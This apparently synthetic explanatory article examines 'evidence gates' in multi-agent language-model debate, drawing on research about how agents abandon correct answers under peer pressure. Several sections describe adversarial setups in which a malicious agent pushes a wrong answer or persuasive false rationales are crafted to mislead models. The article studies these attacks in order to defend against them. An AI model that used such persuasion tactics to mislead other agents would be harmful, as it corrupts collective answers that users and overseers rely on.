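# Requiring evidence before an AI agent adopts another agent's claim

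## What an evidence gate is and the error it is meant to stop

An evidence gate is a rule for systems in which several language models, called agents, answer the same question and exchange messages with their peers. The rule lets an agent replace its own answer with a peer's only if the peer provides a specified kind of support, such as an argument, a quotation from a source or the output of a calculation. Without that support, the agent may not switch to the peer's answer, however confident the peer sounds.

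Multi-agent debate is the best-known procedure in which agents change each other's answers. The agents first answer alone, then read each other's answers and answer again, for one or more rounds. A majority vote usually settles the final answer. Later experiments copy the form of debate used in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). With three ChatGPT agents and two rounds, debate reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a vote among agents that did not see each other's answers. On grade-school word problems, debate scored 85.0%, a single agent 77.0% and a vote 81.0%.

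Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", perhaps because of their training on human feedback. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Agreeableness does no harm when the peer is right, as in one of their worked examples. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent mishandles an unknown and gets a total of 225 gems. The other calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gets 595. After reading this, the first agent changes its answer to 560, and a round later it accepts the correct total of 595.

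*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter example of the opposite case. Asked to name the largest moon in the solar system, one agent correctly answers Ganymede. Its peers assert that the answer is Titan without giving a reason, and the agent changes its answer to Titan.

Peer adoption occurs when an agent switches from its own answer to a peer's. The switch from Ganymede to Titan is harmful adoption because it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If the agent had started with Titan and its peers with Ganymede, the same readiness to switch would have produced beneficial adoption. The agent has no answer key, so in both cases it sees only a disagreement.

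An evidence gate would refuse the change in this exchange because the peers supplied one word and no support. The fallback determines what happens to the agent's answer after a refusal. Usually the agent keeps its old answer, here Ganymede. The same fallback would also preserve a mistaken answer of Titan if the peers said only "Ganymede".

Language models produce their answers partly at random, so an agent that reconsiders its answer may switch from Ganymede to Titan even without reading a peer's message. To measure the peers' influence, an experimenter needs a no-peer control, a run in which the agent reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer messages. Only harmful changes beyond the number seen in that control should be attributed to the peers.

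### How often agents give way

The moon example comes from the paper that introduced BenchForm, a benchmark of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. A model first answers each question alone. In a separate run it answers after six peers have all named the same wrong option and given no reasons. Weng and colleagues then count the questions that the model got right alone and wrong in company. The share was 95.3% for Qwen2-7B, 61.1% for Llama3-8B, 24.4% for GPT-4o and 9.2% for Llama3.1-70B. (The number before the B is a model's size in billions of parameters.)

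A low figure does not by itself show good judgement, because a model may also resist its peers when they are right. In the reverse test, where the six peers name the correct option, Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7% of the questions it had got wrong alone, while Llama3.1-70B corrected only 12.0%. Qwen2-7B follows the group almost regardless of whether the group is right, and Llama3.1-70B resists in both cases. Qwen2-72B was somewhat better than either at distinguishing correct peers from incorrect ones. It corrected 56.1% of its errors when the peers were right and lost 28.9% of its correct answers when they were wrong.

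The peers misled the models more when they had a good record. When the peers answered correctly in five earlier rounds and then gave wrong answers, GPT-4o lost 37.9% of its correct answers, and Llama3-70B's loss rose from 14.7% to 44.4%. A peer's past accuracy is some reason to believe it, but it is not evidence about the current question.

BenchForm compares two separate runs, so chance accounts for part of the change, and its unanimous groups are artificial because they offer no arguments. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) let the agents argue. They ran two-round debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three models. In groups of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, the stronger model had the majority, but the accuracy of the group's vote still fell after the debate. It fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on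 MMLU, a broad set of exam questions; from 58.2% to 50.2% on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge; and from 82.6% to 75.8% on school mathematics.

Other groups did better. Groups of two GPT-4o-mini agents and one weaker agent lost between 0.8 and 2.2 points on MMLU and CommonSenseQA, which is within the standard errors, and a group with one agent of each model gained 5.6 points on MMLU. But Wynn and colleagues found that agents changed more answers from correct to incorrect than from incorrect to correct. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer shared it. Telling the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer did not reduce these losses.

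In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents through three rounds and reported that agents adopted the majority answer at a rate of up to 85.5%. This figure is a rate of agreement and does not tell us how often agents gave way. It comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The main text describes it as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning for the majority's answer, but the appendix defines it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's, whether or not they changed it. On average, 87.2% of the Qwen agents in a team already agreed before reading any messages. In a later test with Qwen3-8B-think, a model that reasons at length before answering, the measure reached 97.4% in a round in which 2.2% of agents changed their answer.

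Their other measurements come closer. They report how many correct answers turned wrong and how many wrong answers turned correct in the last round of debate. They also compare the team's final vote with the vote of a team whose agents revised their answers without peers. GSM-Hard consists of school word problems with large, awkward numbers.

| Model | Test | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, no peers |
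|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

In the second row, corrections and losses roughly cancel out, although Bertalanič and Fortuna call the pattern net-constructive. The 18.9% is a share of the agents that started with a wrong answer, while the 12.9% is a share of those that started with a right one. About 60% of the Qwen agents were right on MMLU-Hard. Out of 100 agents, then, about 7.7 would lose a correct answer (12.9% of 60) and 7.6 would correct a wrong one (18.9% of 40).

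Not every loss in the table is a case of harmful adoption, because an agent can also move to a wrong answer that no peer gave. Ministral's 70.0% loss on GSM-Hard is probably an example. Agreement within those teams fell to 42.3%, against 55.2% without peers, which copying would not easily explain. The no-peer control also matters, because Qwen agents on GSM-Hard lost 6.2% of their correct answers with no peers to read, nearly as many as the 6.9% they lost in debate. The last two columns are better evidence against unguided debate. Teams without peers did better in all six rows, although the two differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Qwen3-8B-think is an exception, with 90.0% after debate on MMLU-Hard and 87.0% without peers, on a sample of 100 questions.

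Larger open models also have trouble, at least in pairs. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examined debates in which the agents initially disagreed and at least one was right. When two Llama 3.3-70B agents debated CommonsenseQA, 86.36% of these cases failed to end in a shared correct answer. That figure includes disagreements that persisted, so it is not a rate of giving way either. Three Qwen3-32B agents, however, raised their accuracy on the harder MMLU Pro from 66.46% to 72.10% by debating. None of these experiments used the frontier models of 2026, whose rates may well differ.

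### Why exchanging answers is not enough

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why debate might help so little. In the paper's model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents that gave that answer.

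Let *p* be the agent's probability of giving the correct answer, *W* its total weight and *n* the number of answers it reads. Suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, exactly as likely to be right as it is. Then it can expect *np* correct answers among the *n*, and its expected new probability is

(*Wp* + *np*) / (*W* + *n*) = *p*.

Suppose an agent has a total weight of 10, with 6 on Ganymede. It then reads five answers, each with a 60% chance of being Ganymede. On average, three of them will be, which brings its weight on Ganymede to 9 out of 15, still 60%. In a particular debate it may read five Ganymedes or none, and its belief will move accordingly, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

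The result depends on the assumption about the peers, which holds for copies of one model that all read each other but not for an agent among better-informed peers. The theoretical model also counts answers and ignores reasons, so it can't account for an argument that exposes a mistake. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a rival model by Hu and colleagues (2025). In the rival model, a single answer that fits the truth better than its competitors raises the expected correctness of the next round. The two results are compatible. Debate helps when some messages carry information that others lack and the agents respond to the difference.

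In experiments with five agents on seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy hardly changed from round to round, which fits the view that debate neither helps nor hurts accuracy on average. For Qwen2.5-7B, a plain vote without debate averaged 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate.

The researchers then deliberately broke the symmetry by making any agent that had given the correct answer keep it for the rest of the debate, while wrong answers could still change. Average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. No working system can do this, because it requires the answer key. When the researchers instead let an agent keep its answer whenever it matched the majority's, accuracy was 75.2%, above ordinary debate but below the plain vote.

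An evidence gate is another substitute for the answer key. It relies on the assumption that correct claims come with good support more often than wrong ones do. For simplicity, we can treat all 7.7 losses and 7.6 corrections among the 100 Qwen agents as adoptions. A gate that blocks half of each leaves the balance at about zero. If it blocks half of the losses but only a fifth of the corrections, about 3.9 losses and 6.1 corrections remain, a net gain of about two correct answers. In this example, a strict gate helps only if it blocks a larger share of harmful adoptions than of beneficial ones.

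### Three kinds of gate

Designers can demand support from the peer, from the agent that wants to switch, or from an outside check.

The loosest gate requires only that the peer give reasons, so a plausible wrong argument passes as easily as a sound one. It blocks "Titan" but allows "Titan, because it is wider than the planet Mercury", which is also true of Ganymede. This gate would have blocked every switch in the BenchForm runs where peers gave answers without reasons, including the beneficial switches. It would have blocked very little in the debates run by Wynn and colleagues or by Bertalanič and Fortuna, where the messages already contained reasoning and agents still gave up correct answers.

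A stricter gate requires the agent to explain why it switched. An agent that switches from Ganymede to Titan must state what was wrong with Ganymede or which point in the peer's message changed its answer. Repeating the peer's answer is no longer enough. However, a language model can still produce a rationalization, a fluent explanation for a switch it would have made anyway.

The strictest gate requires the peer to attach an evidence item, a checkable object such as a quotation, a retrieved passage or the output of a tool. A separate component, the validator, then decides in place of both agents whether the item is authentic and whether it supports the claim. Wynn and colleagues make a related proposal, to reward agents for independently verifying claims, but they did not test it.

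A source can be authentic without supporting the claim it is cited for. A genuine encyclopaedia entry that calls Titan the largest moon of Saturn doesn't show that Titan is the largest moon in the solar system. An astronomy textbook from the 1970s might pass the checks for both authenticity and support and still mislead the agent, because astronomers thought Titan was the largest moon in the solar system until Voyager 1 flew past it in 1980.

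## Writing the rule into the agent's instructions

The simplest way to require evidence is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt, such as "Change your answer only if a peer identifies a specific error in your reasoning." This requires no additional software because the model that answers the question also applies the rule.

Whoever writes the rule has to define what counts as a reason to switch answers. "A peer gave an argument" is much easier to satisfy than "a peer showed that your answer contradicts the question". The writer also has to decide whether the peer or the agent considering the switch must find the error, and what that agent should do when it can't tell who is right.

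### Asking the agent to name the error

A detailed version of the instruction comes from Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FREE-MAD*. An ordinary debate prompt introduces the peers' messages with a line such as "The responses from other agents are as follows" and leaves the agent to update its answer. Cui and colleagues add a warning that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers, and then a procedure:

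1. The agent sets out its own reasoning and conclusion.
2. It decides which peers reasoned correctly and which did not, and describes each error concretely. General comments are not enough. The prompt adds that all the answers so far may be wrong.
3. It checks whether it has made similar mistakes itself.
4. It states whether it will change its answer. If it will, it explains the error in its old reasoning, and if not, it justifies keeping it.

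The agent also may not adopt an answer just because most of its peers hold it. If it can't definitively tell whether the peers are right, it must keep its own answer.

Suppose an agent answers Titan and a peer writes that Ganymede is about 5,270 km across and Titan about 5,150 km. In the third step, the agent can discover that it never compared the diameters, and it may switch to Ganymede. The agent has to find this mistake itself, so the peer does not have to point it out.

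The ban on following the majority discards some information. Suppose four agents answer a question with two equally likely options, and each is right 60% of the time. One agent answers Ganymede and three answer Titan. This split has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.0864 if Titan is correct and 0.6 × 0.4³ = 0.0384 if Ganymede is, so Titan is 69% likely. The calculation assumes that the agents err independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and after a round of debate some of the three may have copied the others. A system can also use the count by considering the agents' first answers at the end, without letting the agents themselves follow the majority.

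Cui and colleagues replace the final vote with a score for every answer that appears during the debate. Each agent's first answer earns 20 points. In the first round of debate, an answer earns another 10 points when an agent keeps it, loses 12.5 when an agent abandons it and earns 15 when an agent newly adopts it. Counting a switch as a sign that the agent has found a better answer makes sense only if agents switch for good reasons.

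The researchers tested each prompt with each way of choosing the final answer, so we can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the scoring. Their eight tests covered word problems with very large numbers, competition mathematics, logic, general knowledge and cryptography. Most teams had four agents and combined Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small, older model, with the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. For AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, three-agent teams used DeepSeek-V3 as the stronger model.

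| Final answer chosen by | Rounds of debate | Ordinary prompt | Free-MAD prompt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 54.06% | 55.73% | +1.67 |
| Majority vote | 2 | 62.71% | 62.50% | −0.21 |
| Scoring | 1 | 61.41% | 64.43% | +3.02 |
| Scoring | 2 | 69.17% | 70.42% | +1.25 |

The instruction accounts for anything from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 3.0. The scoring adds between 6.5 and 8.7 points, so it explains most of the improvement that Cui and colleagues report for the whole system. (The two-round averages leave out the two AIME tests, which is one reason why they are higher.)

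The two-round averages come from six tests of 80 questions each. The gain of 1.25 points is six more correct answers out of 480, and the loss of 0.21 points is one fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The results also vary from test to test. Under a majority vote after two rounds, the instruction raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70% on one set of word problems but lowered it from 63.75% to 58.75% on cryptography.

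This comparison isolates the effect of the whole prompt, so it can't show which part produces any benefit. The benefit could come from naming errors, from the warning about malicious agents, or simply from the extra reasoning the model writes out. A no-peer control in which the agent checks its own work through an equally long procedure would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Telling the agent how open-minded to be

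A rule about what counts as evidence is different from an instruction to be stubborn, though prompts often mix the two. The mathematical model in the Free-MAD paper makes the difference easier to see. There, the probability that an agent gives answer *r* is proportional to

*P*(*r*) × exp(*β* × *S*(*r*)).

*P*(*r*) is the probability that the agent would give the answer without its peers, *S*(*r*) measures how well the answer agrees with the peers' messages, and *β* depends on the prompt.

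For example, an agent might answer Ganymede 60% of the time and Titan 40% of the time on its own. All its peers say Titan, so *S* is 1 for Titan and 0 for Ganymede. If *β* is 1, the probability of Titan rises to 64%. If *β* is 0, it stays at 40%, and if *β* is −1, it falls to 20%. In the last case the agent avoids Titan because its peers said it, which is no better than choosing Titan for the same reason.

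No value of *β* makes an agent accept good arguments and reject bad ones, because *S* measures only agreement. Cui and colleagues expect the agent's criticism of its peers to operate through *P*(*r*) instead, but this is hard to reconcile with their definition of *P*(*r*), which excludes the influence of peers.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, wrote prompts that set an agent's resistance directly. They wanted to know how one malicious agent can mislead a group, and they borrowed a formula for changes of opinion from social science, the Friedkin–Johnsen model:

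new belief = *γ* × first belief + (1 − *γ*) × [*α* × current belief + (1 − *α*) × peers' average belief].

The number *γ* is the agent's attachment to its first belief, and *α* is its resistance to its peers. The average gives more weight to peers that the agent trusts more. If *γ* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.5, an agent that begins 80% confident in Ganymede and reads peers who are on average 20% confident ends the round at 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20%) = 56%. The formula has no separate term for the quality of an argument, yet it explains between 85% and 98% of the variation in the beliefs that the agents reported over ten rounds, depending on the model and the test. The agents may still have responded to the arguments, because the researchers estimated the weights from the debates themselves, and a persuasive argument could show up as a larger weight.

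To vary the resistance, Abedini and colleagues wrote prompts for high, medium and low agreeableness. The medium prompt comes closest to an evidence gate. It permits a substantial change of belief only if the peer does one of the following:

- identifies a condition in the question that the agent missed
- shows that the agent's answer directly contradicts the question
- reveals a significant logical flaw
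- provides evidence that makes the agent's answer clearly less plausible than the peer's.

Unlike the Free-MAD prompt, which tells the agent to search for errors, this prompt requires a peer to expose an error before the agent shifts its belief. An alternative interpretation or a detail that the agent has already considered is not enough. In one of this prompt's examples, the question contains the word "always". The agent should shift its belief if a peer points out that its answer applies only sometimes, but not if the peer merely argues that another option is more common in everyday life.

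The medium prompt also includes an instruction that the agent change its belief roughly 30–40% of the time. According to the prompt, an agent that updates in most rounds is too agreeable, and one that rarely updates is too stubborn.

This quota conflicts with the rule about evidence, because the right number of changes depends on what the peers write. Suppose an agent reads 100 messages that disagree with it, and only 10 expose a real error. To reach the quota's minimum of 30 changes, it has to accept 20 messages that fail the test. If 60 expose a real error, the agent has to reject at least 20 that pass to stay within the 40% ceiling. A number could still remind the agent that most disagreements are not decisive, but a designer would first have to measure how often disagreements are decisive in that team.

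The other two prompts have the same problem more severely. At high agreeableness, the agent must change its belief at least 80% of the time, and it shifts slightly towards a peer even when the peer gives no reason. At low agreeableness, the agent may react only to evidence that makes its answer impossible, and then by no more than 5%. In the prompt's own example, the question rules out anything that uses electricity, and the agent has answered "microwave" with 70% confidence. After a peer points this out, the agent is supposed to shift by 5%, so it still prefers an impossible answer. Abedini and colleagues wrote the prompts this way because they needed agents with a fixed level of resistance. A prompt meant as a gate should leave these limits out.

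Their experiments used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, which tests whether an agent chooses the right software tool for a request. One agent in each group, the attacker, defended a randomly chosen wrong answer for ten rounds. The researchers measured the share of honest agents that began with the correct answer and ended with a wrong one, counting only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker. With the medium prompt and a highly persuasive attacker, the share was 49% for Ministral-3-14B, 22% for Qwen3-235B, 19% for GPT-5 mini, 10% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 9% for GPT-OSS-120B.

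Prompts that made the honest agents more stubborn and persuasive generally reduced these losses. Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, remained highly vulnerable at every setting. Abedini and colleagues suggest that it had difficulty keeping to the character its prompt assigned.

We can't attribute any of this to the evidence criteria, because the three prompts also differ in their quotas and in the size of the shift they allow. The measure counts only harm, so an agent that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

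### Making the peer address a particular agent

In both designs, the agent that reads the messages has to apply the rule. Each peer still sends the same message to everyone, which may not address a particular reader's mistake. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) changed the messages instead.

In the TrueMAD method, the agents first share their answers as usual. Each agent then reads every other agent's reasoning and writes separate advice to each one. The advice may support a step, point out an error, improve an incomplete argument or ask a question. In the example by Du and colleagues, useful advice to the agent that counted 225 gems would be that 35 fewer rubies than 175 diamonds makes 140 rubies. Finally, each agent revises its answer after reading all the answers and the advice addressed to it.

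TrueMAD gives the agent specific advice to evaluate, but it is not a strict gate, because the agent may ignore the advice or switch without any. It also takes more computation than adding a line to a prompt, because four agents write 12 pieces of advice before every revision.

Bao and colleagues ran teams of four Qwen3-30B-A3B agents for five rounds, counting the first answers as a round. They tested the teams on 90 AIME problems, the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond and 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They also ran three controls. In the first, the agents received no individual advice, but the prompt told them to evaluate their peers' answers and respond with support, counterarguments or questions. The other two used as many extra model calls as TrueMAD. One used the calls to write general notes on the debate, and the other used them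 to have each agent criticize its own answer. The table shows the agents' average individual accuracy after the last round.

| Procedure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 23.06% | 52.82% | 77.17% |
| Ordinary debate | 29.81% | 54.12% | 77.88% |
| Debate with the instruction to evaluate peers | 30.37% | 55.26% | 77.96% |
| Debate with general notes | 31.48% | 56.40% | 77.08% |
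| Debate with self-criticism | 33.33% | 54.55% | 75.21% |
| TrueMAD | 35.37% | 58.00% | 79.29% |

The instruction alone added 0.6 points on average, compared with 3.6 for TrueMAD. On AIME, the accuracy of ordinary debate varied by about 2.5 points between runs, so the instruction's 0.6-point gain there is weak evidence that it helped. Bao and colleagues found the same pattern on AIME with two other models. For GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy was 62.87% with ordinary debate, 63.06% with the instruction and 67.31% with TrueMAD. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 23.98%, 24.91% and 27.69%.

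The additional computation explains part of TrueMAD's advantage. Self-criticism produced 3.5 of TrueMAD's 5.6 points on AIME but reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA. Because each procedure started from its own first answers, Bao and colleagues treat the comparison with the controls as supporting evidence rather than proof.

Another measure was the probability that a wrong agent became right divided by the probability that a right agent became wrong. In ordinary debate on AIME, this ratio was 0.85, so right agents were more likely to become wrong than wrong agents were to become right. The instruction raised the ratio only to 0.89, while TrueMAD raised it to 1.96. On TruthfulQA, the instruction lowered the ratio from 4.31 to 3.92, and TrueMAD raised it to 4.81. The ratio also counts changes that agents might have made without peers.

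The instruction did better on one measure. When only one of the four agents was right on TruthfulQA, at least one other agent joined it in the next round in 14.1% of cases under ordinary debate, 25.0% under TrueMAD and 34.3% under the instruction.

### The model as judge of its own compliance

A gate written into the prompt has no separate validator, so the agent that might be wrong also decides whether it has found an error and whether the error justifies a change. Several transcripts that Cui and colleagues published show that the check can fail even when the agent goes through every step of the procedure.

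One word problem in the test gives two cousins, Raymond and Samantha, very large ages. Raymond was born 158,360 years before Samantha, who is now 343,769, and he had a son at the age of 248,911. Raymond is therefore 502,129, and his son was born 253,218 years ago. Under the Free-MAD prompt, the agent subtracted 248,911 from 343,769 and got 94,858, ignoring the age difference between the cousins. It then criticised a peer for ignoring that difference, claimed that its own calculation included it, and kept its wrong answer. The agent given the ordinary prompt was also wrong, answering 248,911.

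Another transcript involves a simple cipher, solved by moving every letter back three places. One peer correctly decoded "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" as "ENCRYPTED WORD", but the agent objected that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED". The agent described a concrete error, as the prompt demands, but the peer hadn't made one. The agent still chose D, the correct option, so a test that checks only the letter would mark its answer as right.

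In a third case, the agent said it would revise its conclusion "based on the collective reasoning of the other agents", which the prompt forbids, but it then kept its existing answer.

These are a few selected transcripts, so we can't use them to estimate how often such failures occur. Stronger models may well follow the procedure better. But finding the flaw in a peer's solution takes much the same skill as solving the problem, so an agent without that skill can complete every step and still get each one wrong, however carefully the instructions are worded.

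In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied debates among stronger and weaker models on logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The agents discuss one character at a time, and after each discussion they may revise their answer about that character's role.

In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is. Violet and Rachel must either both be telling the truth or both be lying, so Olivia's statement is false and she can't be a knight. A peer can give this conclusive argument in two sentences, but an agent that has labelled Olivia a knight and can't follow it has no good option. Under the Free-MAD prompt, the agent keeps the wrong label. Without the gate, it might accept the correction, but only on trust.

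Wu and colleagues found that a debate's success depended most on the models' reasoning ability and the team's diversity. Changing the order of discussion or letting the agents see each other's confidence helped little. Teams improved most when their reasoning was valid, while majority pressure suppressed independent corrections. If ability matters this much, telling a weak model to judge arguments carefully will probably not make it good at judging them. However, the finding concerns whole debates rather than the skill of judging arguments alone. An experimenter could test that skill by giving weak models valid and invalid arguments for the same answers and comparing how often they accept each kind.

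## Accepting a peer's argument as sufficient reason to switch

The loosest evidence requirement lets an agent switch to a peer's answer as soon as the peer gives a plausible argument for it. How well this rule stops confident errors depends on how often a wrong peer can produce a plausible argument.

### What a plausible argument is worth

Suppose an agent thinks its peer is as likely to be right as wrong, and that peers offer a plausible argument 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong (these numbers are invented for illustration). Out of 100 right and 100 wrong messages, 95 right ones and 80 wrong ones would contain a plausible argument. An agent that reads such an argument should therefore raise its estimate that the peer is right from 50% to only about 54% (95/175).

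Suppose instead that the claim has to pass a check, such as a rerun of the peer's calculation, and that 90% of right claims and 5% of wrong claims pass. Out of 100 right claims and 100 wrong ones, 95 would pass, and 90 of those would be right. Passing the check therefore raises the estimated probability that the claim is right from 50% to about 95%.

The general rule is

odds after the message = odds before it × (pass rate when right ÷ pass rate when wrong).

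The fraction in brackets, called the likelihood ratio, is about 1.2 for the argument and 18 for the check. Right claims pass the check slightly less often than they come with a plausible argument, so the check is stronger evidence only because wrong claims rarely pass it. An agent would need 17 independent plausible arguments to raise the odds as much as one passed check does, and copies of one model are unlikely to produce independent arguments.

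The absence of a plausible argument is more informative. Only 5 right and 20 wrong messages lack one, so a peer that can't give one has a 20% chance of being right. Refusing those 25 messages is usually correct, but a gate that refuses only those lets through 80 of the 100 wrong claims. The check lets through 5 wrong claims, but it also blocks 10 right ones.

### Switches that depended on the argument

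We don't know the real pass rates, and they will differ between models and subjects. But Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond when they can read their peers' reasoning as well as their answers, in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o independently answered questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,040 of them. Each agent then reconsidered each disputed question in three separate runs, one with no peer messages, one with only its peers' answers, and one with their answers and reasoning.

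In 487 of the 5,200 agent-question pairs, the agent kept its answer in the first two runs and adopted a peer's answer only when it could read the peer's reasoning. Of these changes, 146 corrected an error, 166 introduced one, and 175 replaced one wrong answer with another, so by this count the arguments did slightly more harm than good.

The count looks worse than it is because the opportunities for harm and benefit were unequal. In a disagreement, an agent with the right answer always has at least one peer with a wrong answer, but an agent with a wrong answer may have no correct peer to follow. Among the wrong agents that kept their answer in the no-peer control, 49.2% had no correct peer.

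The count also leaves out agents that reacted in the opposite way. Of the 1,466 correct agents that were stable without peers, 295 adopted a wrong answer when they saw only answers. Hao and colleagues' reported rates imply that about 380 did so when they also saw reasoning. That is an increase of about 85, although 166 agents gave up a correct answer only in the run with reasoning. About 80 agents must therefore have followed a wrong answer when it came without reasons but not when the reasons were visible, so reading a bad argument can evidently lead an agent to reject a wrong answer.

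A fairer comparison considers only wrong agents that had a correct peer. It also accounts for how many of the four peers shared the agent's first answer, because an agent is less likely to switch when peers agree with it. Among agents that kept their answer in the no-peer control, the table shows the share that switched to a peer's answer.

| Peers sharing the agent's answer | Harmful adoption, answers only | Harmful adoption, with reasoning | Beneficial adoption, answers only | Beneficial adoption, with reasoning |
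|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |
| Average, same mix of rows for both groups | 24.4% | 32.1% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

On average, beneficial adoption exceeded harmful adoption in both runs, so the agents were not switching indiscriminately. This is the best evidence for letting agents read and follow each other. However, the gap was 8.8 percentage points when the agents saw only answers and 8.3 when they also saw reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised harmful adoption by 7.7 points and beneficial adoption by 7.3, so it made the agents more willing to switch but no more selective.

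We can roughly compare these results with the likelihood ratios in the example. Dividing beneficial by harmful adoption gives about 1.4 for bare answers and 1.3 for answers with reasoning. Both are much closer to the plausible argument's ratio of 1.2 than to the check's 18.

The first row is an exception to the general pattern. Of the 98 agents that were alone in being right, 94 gave up the correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning. Lone wrong agents corrected themselves less often, but the two groups are not quite alike, because a lone right agent faces four wrong peers, while a lone wrong agent may have only one correct peer among the four. Still, the result is worrying because a team most needs an agent to hold out when it is the only one that is right.

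Over all 5,200 cases, individual accuracy was 42.2% without peers, 44.5% with the peers' answers and 45.9% with answers and reasoning. The answers therefore added 2.3 points and the reasoning another 1.4. But the team's majority vote on all 4,900 questions in the sample was no more accurate when the agents had read their peers' reasoning than when they had reconsidered alone (77.35% in both cases).

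### One wrong answer presented four ways

In an ordinary debate, the quality of an argument varies along with the answer it supports and the number of peers behind it. Hao and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which a single peer gave a fixed wrong answer and only the presentation changed. The agent's prompt stated that its previous answer had been the correct option. The peer's message then took one of four forms:

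- the wrong answer alone
- the wrong answer with an assertion that it was correct
- the wrong answer with generic text, for example that the option fits the overall context and nothing clearly excludes it
- the wrong answer with a plausible but false rationale about that particular question.

GPT-5.4 wrote the false rationales. Each model received the same 500 cases in each form, and the table shows how often it adopted the wrong answer.

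| Presentation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion of correctness | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Rationale about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

A gate that checks only for the presence of reasoning would pass both the generic text and the specific rationale. Compared with a plain assertion, the generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash only half as likely, and it made almost no difference to Qwen3-Plus. A gate that also tested for relevance could reject the generic text, but it would still admit the specific rationale, which misled all three models most often.

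In these cases, adding a rationale to a wrong answer raised a peer's chance of convincing GPT-4o from 64.4% to 87.0%. This suggests that accepting an argument as sufficient reason to switch could increase harmful adoption if the rule led peers to write arguments they would otherwise have left out. A language model can easily write a rationale for whichever answer it has to defend.

The rates do not apply to ordinary debates, because Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o seemed to have gone from right to wrong after reading peers' reasoning. Also, the "previous answer" in the prompt was GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In another 193, GPT-4o had originally chosen the answer that the peer now proposed, which probably explains part of the high rate for the answer alone.

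The messages also differed in length. The generic text was about 130 tokens longer than the assertion (a token is a word or part of a word), and the specific rationale was about 100 tokens longer again, so the table doesn't separate the effect of content from the effect of length. In another version of the experiment with different messages, GPT-4o chose the peer's wrong answer in 8.2% of cases when it saw no peer message, 63.6% when it saw the bare answer, 65.6% with generic text, and 77.8% with the specific rationale. The effect of generic text thus depends on its wording and on the model, while the specific rationale was the most persuasive form in every version.

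A follow-up also casts some doubt on the first experiment. Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept the correct answer both without peers and when shown a bare wrong answer. When they reran these cases with somewhat different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the bare wrong answer 45.5% of the time. An agent that resists a bare answer once may not resist it the next time, so some of the 487 changes that seemed to depend on the peers' reasoning might have occurred without it.

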